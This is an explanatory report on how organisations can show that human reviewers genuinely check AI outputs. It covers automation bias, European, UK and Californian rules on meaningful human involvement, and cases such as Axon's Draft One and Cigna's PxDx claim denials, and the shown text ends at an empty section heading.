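# Verifying human oversight of AI outputs: evidence, tests, and the choice between runtime and process controls

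## What reviewing an AI output involves, and why a signature does not prove it

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors what an AI system produces and can intervene when it is wrong. Organisations use it where a bad output can harm someone. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has scored, a doctor checks an AI-drafted reply to a patient, or a caseworker decides a benefit claim with an AI recommendation to consider. Many laws and internal policies require such a person, and some forbid that person to rely on the system. The reviewer is whoever has the job of checking an output, before or after it takes effect.

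*TechDispatch #2/2025* (EDPS, 2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, defines human oversight as having at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It warns that adding a human does not by itself improve outcomes. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe.

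In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system recommends granting or refusing 1,000 claims each week, and 50 of the recommendations are wrong. Five reviewers work 30 hours each, which gives them 9 minutes per claim. That may be enough time to check a claim with two payslips but far too little for one with a year of self-employed accounts. Each reviewer handles 200 claims a week and sees, on average, 10 wrong recommendations, or about one every three hours. Nobody in the office knows how many recommendations are wrong or which ones. At the end of the week, all 1,000 decisions on file have a reviewer's name under them, but the names don't show how carefully anyone checked the claims.

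### Present, approved, validated, effective

A manager who points to those 1,000 names could be claiming that a reviewer was present, that they approved the recommendation, that they validated it, or that the review was effective. People often confuse these claims, and evidence for one can be very weak evidence for the next.

A person's presence means only that they had a place in the procedure. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but, as EDPS points out, the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) treats that kind of power, which it calls "causal power", as a condition of effective oversight, along with "epistemic access",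 which is access to the information needed for an informed decision.

Approval is a stronger claim because it means the output could not take effect until the person said yes. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this arrangement a gate, in contrast to a switch, where the decision goes ahead unless somebody stops it. A gate guarantees that a person must act before the recommendation affects the claimant, but that person may click "approve" without thinking, and Baum and Laux conclude that someone who does so is not an overseer. EDPS similarly considers a decision to be in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to assess the risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say and frequently followed the tool's recommendation. That pattern may suggest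 that they deferred to it, but officers who studied every case would also agree with a good tool most of the time.

A reviewer validates a recommendation when she tests it against something else. A review is effective when it catches and corrects wrong outputs at a useful rate. Diligent validation does not guarantee an effective review. Suppose the five reviewers check every recommendation, catch 40 of the 50 wrong ones, and mistakenly overturn 60 of the 950 correct ones. The office would then issue 70 wrong decisions a week, compared with 50 if there were no review.

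Good results can also mislead, because reviewers who approve everything unread still get 950 of their 1,000 decisions right. Auditors of company accounts face the same problem. Their US regulator, the PCAOB, tells them in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that they cannot infer that a control works from the absence of detected errors in the accounts, and that confirming a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself" that a management review is effective.

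### Validation and reliance

Validation means checking an output against evidence other than the output itself, in a way that could show it to be wrong. If an AI refuses a claim because the claimant's income is too high, a reviewer validates the refusal by adding up the payslips and comparing the total with the income limit, ready to reject the refusal if the total is below the limit. Reading the AI's reasons and finding them sensible is not validation, because the reasons are part of the output. Opening the payslips is not enough either if the reviewer would accept the refusal whatever they showed.

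A decision relies on an AI output if it would have been different had the output been different or absent. So a reviewer can agree with an output without relying on it. For example, a reviewer might read a claim before opening the AI's recommendation, see from the payslips that the household is £200 over the limit, and write down "refuse". If the AI also recommends refusal, she agrees and signs, but she would have refused the claim even if the AI had recommended granting it or made no recommendation.

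The same point shapes how researchers measure reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from her own:

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

Here $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ is the AI's recommendation and $y^{H}$ is what the person would have recommended before seeing it. When the two recommendations match, the level is undefined. Suppose the reviewers' first judgements differ from the AI's on 80 of the 1,000 claims, and they follow the AI on 60 of those. Their reliance level is 60/80, or 75%, and the other 920 claims are not counted. Calculating this level requires knowing each reviewer's first judgement, which an ordinary case file does not contain.

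Reliance in this sense is neither good nor bad, but much of the research adds a judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), for example, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Guo and colleagues object that this scoring mixes up misjudging how accurate the AI is with failing to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. They instead compare how often a person follows the AI with how often a rational decision-maker would, given the same information.

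A reviewer can validate an output and still rely on it. Suppose the AI flags a savings account that the claimant did not declare, and the reviewer confirms it with the bank and refuses the claim. She has validated the output, but her decision still relied on it, because she would have granted the claim without the flag. An office that must validate outputs therefore has to prove something different from an office that is forbidden to rely on them.

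Editing is a poor sign that a reviewer has validated an AI output. Suppose the AI drafts a refusal letter that gives the claimant's monthly income as £2,100, when the payslip says £1,200. The reviewer shortens the letter, corrects a spelling and softens the opening, but never looks at the payslip. The file then shows a heavily revised letter that still has the wrong income. For this reason, *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) keeps separate records of how a text was transformed and how anyone checked it.

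In a 2025 study, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians a simulated inbox of 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to the PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. If those ranges describe the four drafts individually, at most 9 physicians sent any given draft unedited, while at least 13 failed to deal adequately with its error, so at least 4 edited the draft but did not fix the error. Medical Economics reports that 19 of the 20 sent at least one reply containing an error. Because the inbox was simulated, the physicians may have taken less care than they would at work.

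### Why capable people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. It can lead people to miss a problem that the system failed to flag, or to act on wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one way to measure it, which is to count the cases where a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced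 readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Other experiments found much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four without the bias used specialists on tasks that fitted their work. People who have no reason to check may not check, which could account for a good part of the effect. The radiologists don't fit this explanation well, since they were specialists looking at mammograms. But the suggestions they received were wrong six times as often as those in the benefits office, so the percentages should not be applied to its reviewers.

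A lower error rate does not make the reviewer's job easier. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial control rooms, argued that automation leaves people with a task they do badly. She cited vigilance experiments showing that after roughly half an hour, even a keen observer can no longer properly watch a display that hardly ever changes. Operators also stop monitoring equipment properly once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers "without noticing what they are". Meanwhile, the skills they would need to take over fade from lack of use. A worse problem is that the plant installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. A benefits reviewer works through separate files instead of watching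 a display, so the half-hour limit does not apply directly, but errors are rare in her work too. She goes about three hours, on average, between one wrong recommendation and the next, and each correct one in between makes checking seem more like a waste of time. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) applies Bainbridge's point to people who delegate work to AI agents.

### Runtime controls and process controls

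An office that wants its reviewers to validate can change the software they use or the organisation they work in. A runtime control is a technical mechanism that allows, blocks, delays, escalates or records an action while the system is operating. In the benefits office, the software could have an approval gate that holds every refusal until a reviewer approves it, or it could hide the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has entered her own decision.

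A process control is an organisational measure such as assigned authority, training, staffing, procedure, audit or sanction. The office could give its reviewers written authority to overrule the AI without asking a manager. It could also have a senior caseworker re-examine 20 closed claims every month. The law firm DLA Piper cites further examples from an EDPS checklist on human intervention, including escalation procedures and root-cause analysis after a failure.

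Software can play a part in both kinds of control. An audit that draws its sample by computer is still a process control, because it does not stop any claims while they are being processed. Each kind can fail without the other. A gate on every refusal achieves little if the necessary check takes 20 minutes and staffing allows only 9. A reviewer with full authority to overrule the AI cannot use it if the screen offers no way to do so. Under the EDPS (2026) checklist, oversight should include organisational practices, training and technical safeguards, and should be more formal and robust where the risk to people is higher.

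Whoever runs or inspects this office needs to know what would show that the five reviewers validate the recommendations they sign. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of possible tests, from a checklist on which an auditor ticks off training and a stop button to a study of whether reviewers detect wrong outputs. The checklist is cheap but may certify a review that catches nothing. The study measures whether reviewers catch errors, which is what matters, but it takes money and expertise, and its results may not carry over to another office. The manager or inspector also needs to know which kind of control, runtime or process, would make the reviewers validate a recommendation when they have 9 minutes for the next claim.

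## What the law requires of a reviewer, and who has to prove it

An inspector visiting the benefits office has to know what the law requires of the five reviewers before she can judge whether they comply. In Europe most of the answer comes from data protection law, which restricts decisions that software takes alone. It does not directly order anyone to check an AI output, but an organisation that wants to avoid the restrictions needs a person who really takes part in the decision. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets duties for the companies that build high-risk AI systems and for the organisations that use them.

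### Article 22 and the "token gesture"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, notes that the data protection authorities read this right as a prohibition, so it binds an organisation even if nobody complains. An organisation may still let software decide alone if a contract with the person makes that necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

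An organisation could try to avoid the article by paying someone to click "approve" and then claiming that the decision was not "solely" automated. European data protection authorities ruled this out in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. *Automated Decision Making*, which Binns and Gallo wrote in 2019 while working for the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarises these guidelines and the UK's own. A reviewer's involvement must be active and "not just a token gesture". She must have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and she must not routinely apply it. She must also weigh up the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account.

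Considering all the input data comes close to validation, since the payslips are part of that data. But a reviewer can be meaningfully involved without getting the right answer. She meets the test if she reads every payslip, weighs it against the recommendation and still overlooks an error, or if she follows the AI's advice after weighing it. An office could therefore stay outside Article 22 with reviewers who catch few errors, so it needs separate evidence that their review is effective.

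In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for taking decisions about drivers with no human involved. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers rated them too low, and permanently closed the accounts of drivers whose ratings stayed low. The case covered incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that worked on the case, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports the company's reply that its policies include human reviews. The authority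 looked at whether anyone had intervened in these particular deactivations, whatever the policies provided for, and found that nobody had. The case therefore does not settle how much a reviewer needs to do.

### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender turned down an applicant known in the case as OQ, SCHUFA told her the score but would not disclose how it had weighted her data, arguing that its customers took the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision,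 SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

The CJEU did not define "strongly". Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, an analysis from a London barristers' chambers, quotes the court's remark that a poor score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU took that description from the German court that referred the case, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out.

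This makes the ruling hard to apply where a person reviews the score before a claim is refused. Suppose the benefits office buys its recommendations from a software company and refuses 98% of the claims that the software marks for refusal. That rate doesn't show whether the reviewers check the claims themselves. If they follow the software blindly, the software company may be taking the decisions, with duties of its own under Article 22. If they check every payslip and find that the software is nearly always right, it is much harder to argue that they draw strongly on it. Where the office runs the software itself, it is responsible for both the score and the decision, so the question is again whether the reviewer was meaningfully involved.

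### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, notes that they do not apply to earlier decisions. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", a test that was previously only in guidance. Anyone who applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person from data about them. Article 22D lets a minister make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

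UK law now makes it easier to make decisions without a human reviewer. An organisation may generally let software take significant decisions alone, provided it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. A benefits office that wanted software to decide disability claims alone would need the claimant's explicit consent or, more realistically, both a legal basis for the decision and a substantial public interest.

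The ICO explains how it would apply the new test in a draft guidance chapter on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026). A reviewer should assess the decision while she can still affect the outcome. She should have the discretion and authority to change it, and enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. She should also consider the data on which the decision was based. The ICO expects her to do this for every decision she makes about a person. Ad hoc spot checks aren't sufficient, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement, but a manager can still use them to find out whether reviewers do their job.

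The draft also excludes some people who might seem to be involved. Designing the system doesn't count, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. Entering the data doesn't count either, nor does handling complaints, which happens after the decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides whether to raise a customer's credit limit, and an employee looks at the case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO treats that decision as lacking meaningful human involvement, although the challenge may well lead to a proper human review.

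None of this guidance is final. The ICO opened its consultation on 31 March 2026 (Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*). By July the consultation had closed, and the ICO's *Technology* page, which lists guidance in preparation, gave winter 2026 as the date for the final version. The ICO still described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November. Regulations also require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions (Burges Salmon, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). Until these texts appear, the draft is good evidence of what the ICO expects, but the ICO could still change its criteria.

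### The manager who glanced at the "red" candidates

The ICO published the draft and a report on automated tools in recruitment on the same day. It had spoken with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

The report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* (ICO) explains that most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions. The tools analysed material such as written applications and skills tests and scored each candidate for "fit", using weights the recruiter had set. Employers generally required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates by hand, and they argued that this made the human involvement meaningful. But they could not consistently show how they had reduced the risk that managers would rely too heavily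 on the scores when many people applied. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. It concluded that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

In an example from the ICO, a manager can see each candidate's overall score (red, amber or green) and a copy of their answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, may review some amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO thinks that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections and that they are solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked to reject each candidate.

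A single manager, using one tool in one round of hiring, can be meaningfully involved in some decisions and not in others. The employer therefore has to ask what happened to each candidate. It is not enough to show that the tool has a review screen, that the manager attended the training, or even that the manager reviews many applications carefully. The rejected candidates matter most, because they are the ones who lost the job and whose answers nobody read.

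An average review time can hide this kind of failure. A benefits reviewer with 30 hours for 200 claims could spend 17 minutes on each of 100 claims and 1 minute on each of the others. Her average would be 9 minutes, the same as if she had spent equal time on every claim, but software may in effect have decided the 100 claims that she reviewed for only a minute each.

Glancing at a software score is different from skimming an application, which recruiters did long before they had software. A recruiter who skims a CV and rejects it is still judging the CV, however badly, but a manager who glances at a red label and rejects the candidate adds nothing to the score. The ICO's criteria don't require equal time for every candidate, and some cases need only a quick look. Some automatic filters also only apply a decision the business has already made. The draft guidance gives the example of a business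 that decides in advance which payment cards it accepts.

The ICO lets employers either make sure a person is meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate, or accept that the software decides and provide the Article 22C safeguards. An employer that calls its tool "decision support" while managers rubber-stamp the rejections does neither. Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is, and the ICO's key finding is only that many employers are "likely" doing it. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

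### The EU AI Act: making oversight possible

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, and its duties on human oversight apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. Article 14 mainly requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design must enable them to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system.

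Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces from a station camera with a watchlist. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Article 12 requires all high-risk systems to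 be able to log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must at least cover when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who took part in verifying the result.

An inspector can see from such a log whether two people confirmed a match, which she can't learn from most case files. But the minimum entries don't show whether either person compared the faces. Two officers who each clicked "confirm" after a second would leave the same names as two who studied the images for ten minutes. The entries also don't have to record whether the second officer could see the first one's answer, although Article 14 calls for separate verification.

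None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most stand-alone systems, but the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's note, gives the new dates in Article 113. High-risk systems in fields such as employment, biometrics and access to essential services must comply from 2 December 2027. Those built into products covered by the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, Section A, must comply from 2 August 2028. The rest of the Act kept its general start date of 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

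The amendments left the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 26 unchanged but altered some related rules. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. It now requires them to take measures that support this knowledge, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Under Article 26, deployers will still need competent, trained people to oversee high-risk systems. The European Commission can also limit the duties in Articles 12 and 14 for high-risk systems in certain products, where product safety law already gives equal or better protection.

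Article 14 requires a provider to make oversight possible, and the provider can meet that duty before anyone has reviewed an output. If a company sells the benefits office a system with a clear override button, a good manual and a warning about automation bias, the system's design may comply even if the reviewers approve everything unread. Article 26 requires the office to choose competent reviewers and give them authority, but the office can do both without finding out whether they check the claims. A strict regulator might interpret the requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system more broadly, and ask the provider for tests in which users detected wrong outputs. Those tests would still be evidence only about the system and its test users. Apart from the logs of biometric matches, these articles do not require a record that somebody assessed a particular output.

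The UK's 2025 Act contains the same contrast. For the intelligence services, it treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". If an intelligence officer had the chance to reject a result but never looked at it, the decision would not count as entirely automated. A caseworker who did the same with a benefit claim would not satisfy Article 22A, which requires the person to be involved in taking the decision.

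### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decisions in 2025, and according to Rijo, businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant matters such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement.

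The regulations define that involvement in three parts. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision, must review and analyse the output together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If the reviewer fails to meet any of these requirements, the business must give people notice of the technology, access to information about it and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out.

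The definition requires the reviewer to carry out the review as well as be able to. A hiring manager who studied a candidate's score for an hour but never opened the application would not meet it, because she would not have analysed the other relevant information. The rules apply to businesses, so they would not cover a public benefits office, but its manager could still use the definition as a short test of what a reviewer does.

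### A list that an inspector can use

These texts differ in force and scope, but they overlap enough to form a working list. The last column lists what an inspector would have to examine to check each item.

| What to check | Where it comes from | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| The system lets the reviewer disregard or reverse an output | AI Act, Article 14 | The system |
| The reviewer has authority to change the outcome | European guidelines; ICO draft; California; AI Act, Article 26 | Each reviewer |
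| The reviewer can interpret the output and knows its limits | ICO draft; AI Act, Articles 14 and 26; in part California | Each reviewer |
| The reviewer acted before the decision took effect | ICO draft | Each decision |
| The reviewer considered the case data as well as the output | European guidelines; ICO draft; California | Each decision |
| Two people separately confirmed the match | AI Act, Article 14, for remote biometric identification | Each match |
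| A record shows how the person was involved | ICO draft; AI Act, Article 12, for the names of those who verify biometric matches | Each decision |

An inspector can check an override button once for the whole office, and can check each reviewer's authority and training once. But the inspector would have to look at individual claims to find out whether a reviewer considered the payslips, and the office decides 1,000 claims a week.

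### Who has to prove it

When a benefits claimant says that nobody really looked at her case, the result may depend on who has to prove it. Article 5(2) of the GDPR, which UK law retains, requires an organisation to show that it follows the regulation's basic principles, including lawful and fair processing. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the CJEU relied partly on this duty when it held that an organisation sued for damages must prove that its security measures were appropriate. The case did not concern human review, but its reasoning carries over fairly well because a benefits office also holds the files and controls the procedure, while the claimant sees only a letter.

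Claimants have a right to information about automated decisions. Rijo describes a CJEU ruling of February 2025 under which organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that pleads trade secrets must put that claim to an authority or court and cannot simply refuse to answer. But the right covers only automated decisions, so an office that insists its reviewers took the decision can also insist that it owes no such explanation. The claimant may then need to show that the decision was automated before she can get the information that would help her show it.

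Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), a law firm's summary of the ICO's position, explains that decisions may in effect count as solely automated if the reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. An organisation's regular risk reports should flag such reviewers.

Routine agreement does not by itself show that a reviewer failed to assess the outputs, since even a perfect reviewer will usually agree with a good system. But the more often she agrees, the less anyone can tell from her decisions whether she assessed anything, so she needs other evidence that she did. A careful reviewer who keeps no record of her work could be in the same position as a colleague who approved everything unread. That may seem unfair, but otherwise an office could defend any number of unread approvals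 by saying that its software was good. In a post inviting comments on a planned framework for auditing AI, the ICO wrote that such decisions "may" count as automated, so this was an early view and not a binding rule.

An organisation's own account of its checking is weak evidence. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government study of organisations that had adopted AI, in which 84% said they checked automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. Many of the employers in the ICO's recruitment report would presumably have answered similarly. The impact assessment also notes that 1% of UK businesses reported using automated decision-making in 2024, and suggests the figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. The recruitment findings give reason to doubt that explanation, since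 most of those employers also described their tools as decision support.

When the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, the provider will have a clearer duty to prove compliance than the office will. If an authority asks, the provider must demonstrate that its system meets the design requirements, including those on human oversight. The office, as deployer, must cooperate with the authority and keep its logs, but the Act places no general duty on it to demonstrate that its reviewers assessed each output. If the office deletes its logs after the six-month minimum, they may no longer exist when a claimant brings a case a year after her refusal.

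For now, the most direct instruction on evidence is one sentence in the ICO's draft criteria, which says organisations should keep a record of how the human was involved in the decision. The sentence does not specify what the record should contain.

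## What sign-offs, logs, review times and override rates can show

The ICO wants organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision, and most offices already keep some such records. The benefits office could have its reviewers' signatures, a log of approvals, the AI's drafts, how long each claim was open on screen, and, for each reviewer, a list of the documents opened, the written reasons, and the number of recommendations overturned. These records can be good evidence that a review did not happen, but they are much weaker evidence that one did.

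### Signatures and approval logs

An attestation is a reviewer's signed statement that she reviewed an output. If nobody else used her account, it proves that she accepted responsibility for the output, but it doesn't prove that she read it, because a person can sincerely accept the blame for something she hasn't read. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), guidance for the state's agencies, relies heavily on this kind of responsibility. Before releasing an output, the reviewer should be able to say honestly that she will take the blame if it is wrong. In many cases she can meet the requirement by signing a document or closing a ticket, with no separate log. That is reasonable for an internal memo, and Oregon asks for more where the risk is higher.

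An approval log adds the time, the claim and the reviewer's account. An inspector can use it to check whether the approval came before the refusal letter went out. She can also find patterns that are hard to explain innocently, such as 60 separate approvals in one minute. Normal spacing is much less informative, because a reviewer could open a claim, do something else and click "approve" nine minutes later. The log may also make careful review look careless if the software lets reviewers approve claims in batches, since one considered click could appear as 60 instant ones.

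### Draft One and the missing drafts

Draft One, from the US company Axon, uses a language model to write police reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. The officer should correct the draft, fill in the gaps the software leaves in brackets, and sign an acknowledgement that she has reviewed the report and made the necessary edits. She then copies the text into the police report. In July 2025 the digital-rights group EFF reported that the draft disappears when she closes the window. The logs that a police department can export show that an officer requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed the Draft One settings, but not what the AI wrote or what the officer edited.

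An Axon product manager said the company does not store the original draft "by design", because it does not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. Another Axon employee argued that an officer who types a report in a word processor does not have to keep every version either. EFF replies that a Draft One report has two authors instead of one.

The difference matters when someone wants to know whether the officer checked. Suppose a report includes the claim that a suspect "made a threatening gesture". Draft One processes only the audio, which doesn't capture gestures. The officer may have signed something the AI made up, or she may have added an accurate detail from memory. A court that has only the signed final report can't tell whether the AI or the officer wrote the sentence.

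Some departments could not list the reports that AI had helped to write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports "are not searchable". The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because staff could search for the sentence in its reports that discloses the use of Draft One. Axon tracked which reports used Draft One and exported the data for police in Frederick, Colorado. It also told them about a bug that had let officers bypass, at least three times, the guardrails meant to stop them from submitting reports they hadn't read. These guardrails can include planted sentences that the officer has to remove. EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, but these findings come from Axon's manuals and emails, its employees' statements and the departments' replies.

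California's Senate Bill 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires police to keep more records of how AI was used in their reports. According to *SB 524*, a law firm's note, it covers report narratives that AI drafts from body-camera or vehicle-camera recordings or from an officer's dictation. The California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis for legislators, explains that each agency must have a policy requiring the official report to identify the AI program and carry the signature of the officer who prepared it. A California State Senate press release adds that the agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, and must identify the footage used and the person who created the report. Before the bill passed, EFF pointed out that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply.

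An auditor can now compare the first draft with the footage to find the AI's errors, then check the final report to see which ones the officer corrected. Over a few hundred reports, she could calculate the share of errors that officers caught. She still could not tell whether an officer had checked a draft that was correct from the start and was filed unchanged. Legislators narrowed the audit-trail requirement before passing the bill, and it does not cover how long the officer spent on the draft or whether the officer replayed the recording.

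### 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known dispute over review time concerns the US health insurer Cigna. Its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis code. If Cigna's coverage policy does not treat the procedure as medically necessary for that diagnosis, the claim goes to a company doctor, who can sign the denial. PxDx seems to be a simple matching program, but the doctor has the same job as any reviewer of an automated recommendation.

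Drawing on internal company documents, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a single month. Her signature was on the letter denying coverage of a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician who suspected from the vague wording that she had not taken much care.

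Cigna told ProPublica, which published the article, that the reporting was "biased and incomplete". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides in the lawsuit that followed, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. But the number of denials is troubling even without that figure. A doctor who spent 160 hours in a month only on reviewing 60,000 claims would have less than 10 seconds for each, which is too little time to read a patient's medical file.

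In the same filing, Cigna says its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. It does not say that they read the files. If 50 patients had the same test and none had a diagnosis that the policy accepts, a doctor could apply the policy to all 50 at once, and her average time per claim would be tiny even though she had done everything Cigna asked. So a short review time proves that a reviewer did not do some particular piece of work, but someone must still decide whether the law required that work. The patients argue that California law and Cigna's own promises required a physician to decide every claim individually. Cigna replies that they have not shown how a process like PxDx breaks the law.

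No court has settled this. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' main claim, which was for the benefits themselves, but let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed. As Courthouse News notes, a judge at that stage decides only whether a claim is plausible. By August 2026, one more plaintiff had left under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two of the six named in that ruling, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

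The 2025 ruling also removed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their claims. A patient may therefore need a record showing that the software handled her claim before she can challenge the review. The insurer holds that record, as Axon held the equivalent record for the police in Frederick.

Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that about 80% of appealed denials in the dispute were overturned. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and they can submit medical evidence that the first doctor never had, so this figure is not the error rate of the original denials. Appeals are still worth recording because someone reviews the claim again each time.

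### How much a longer review proves

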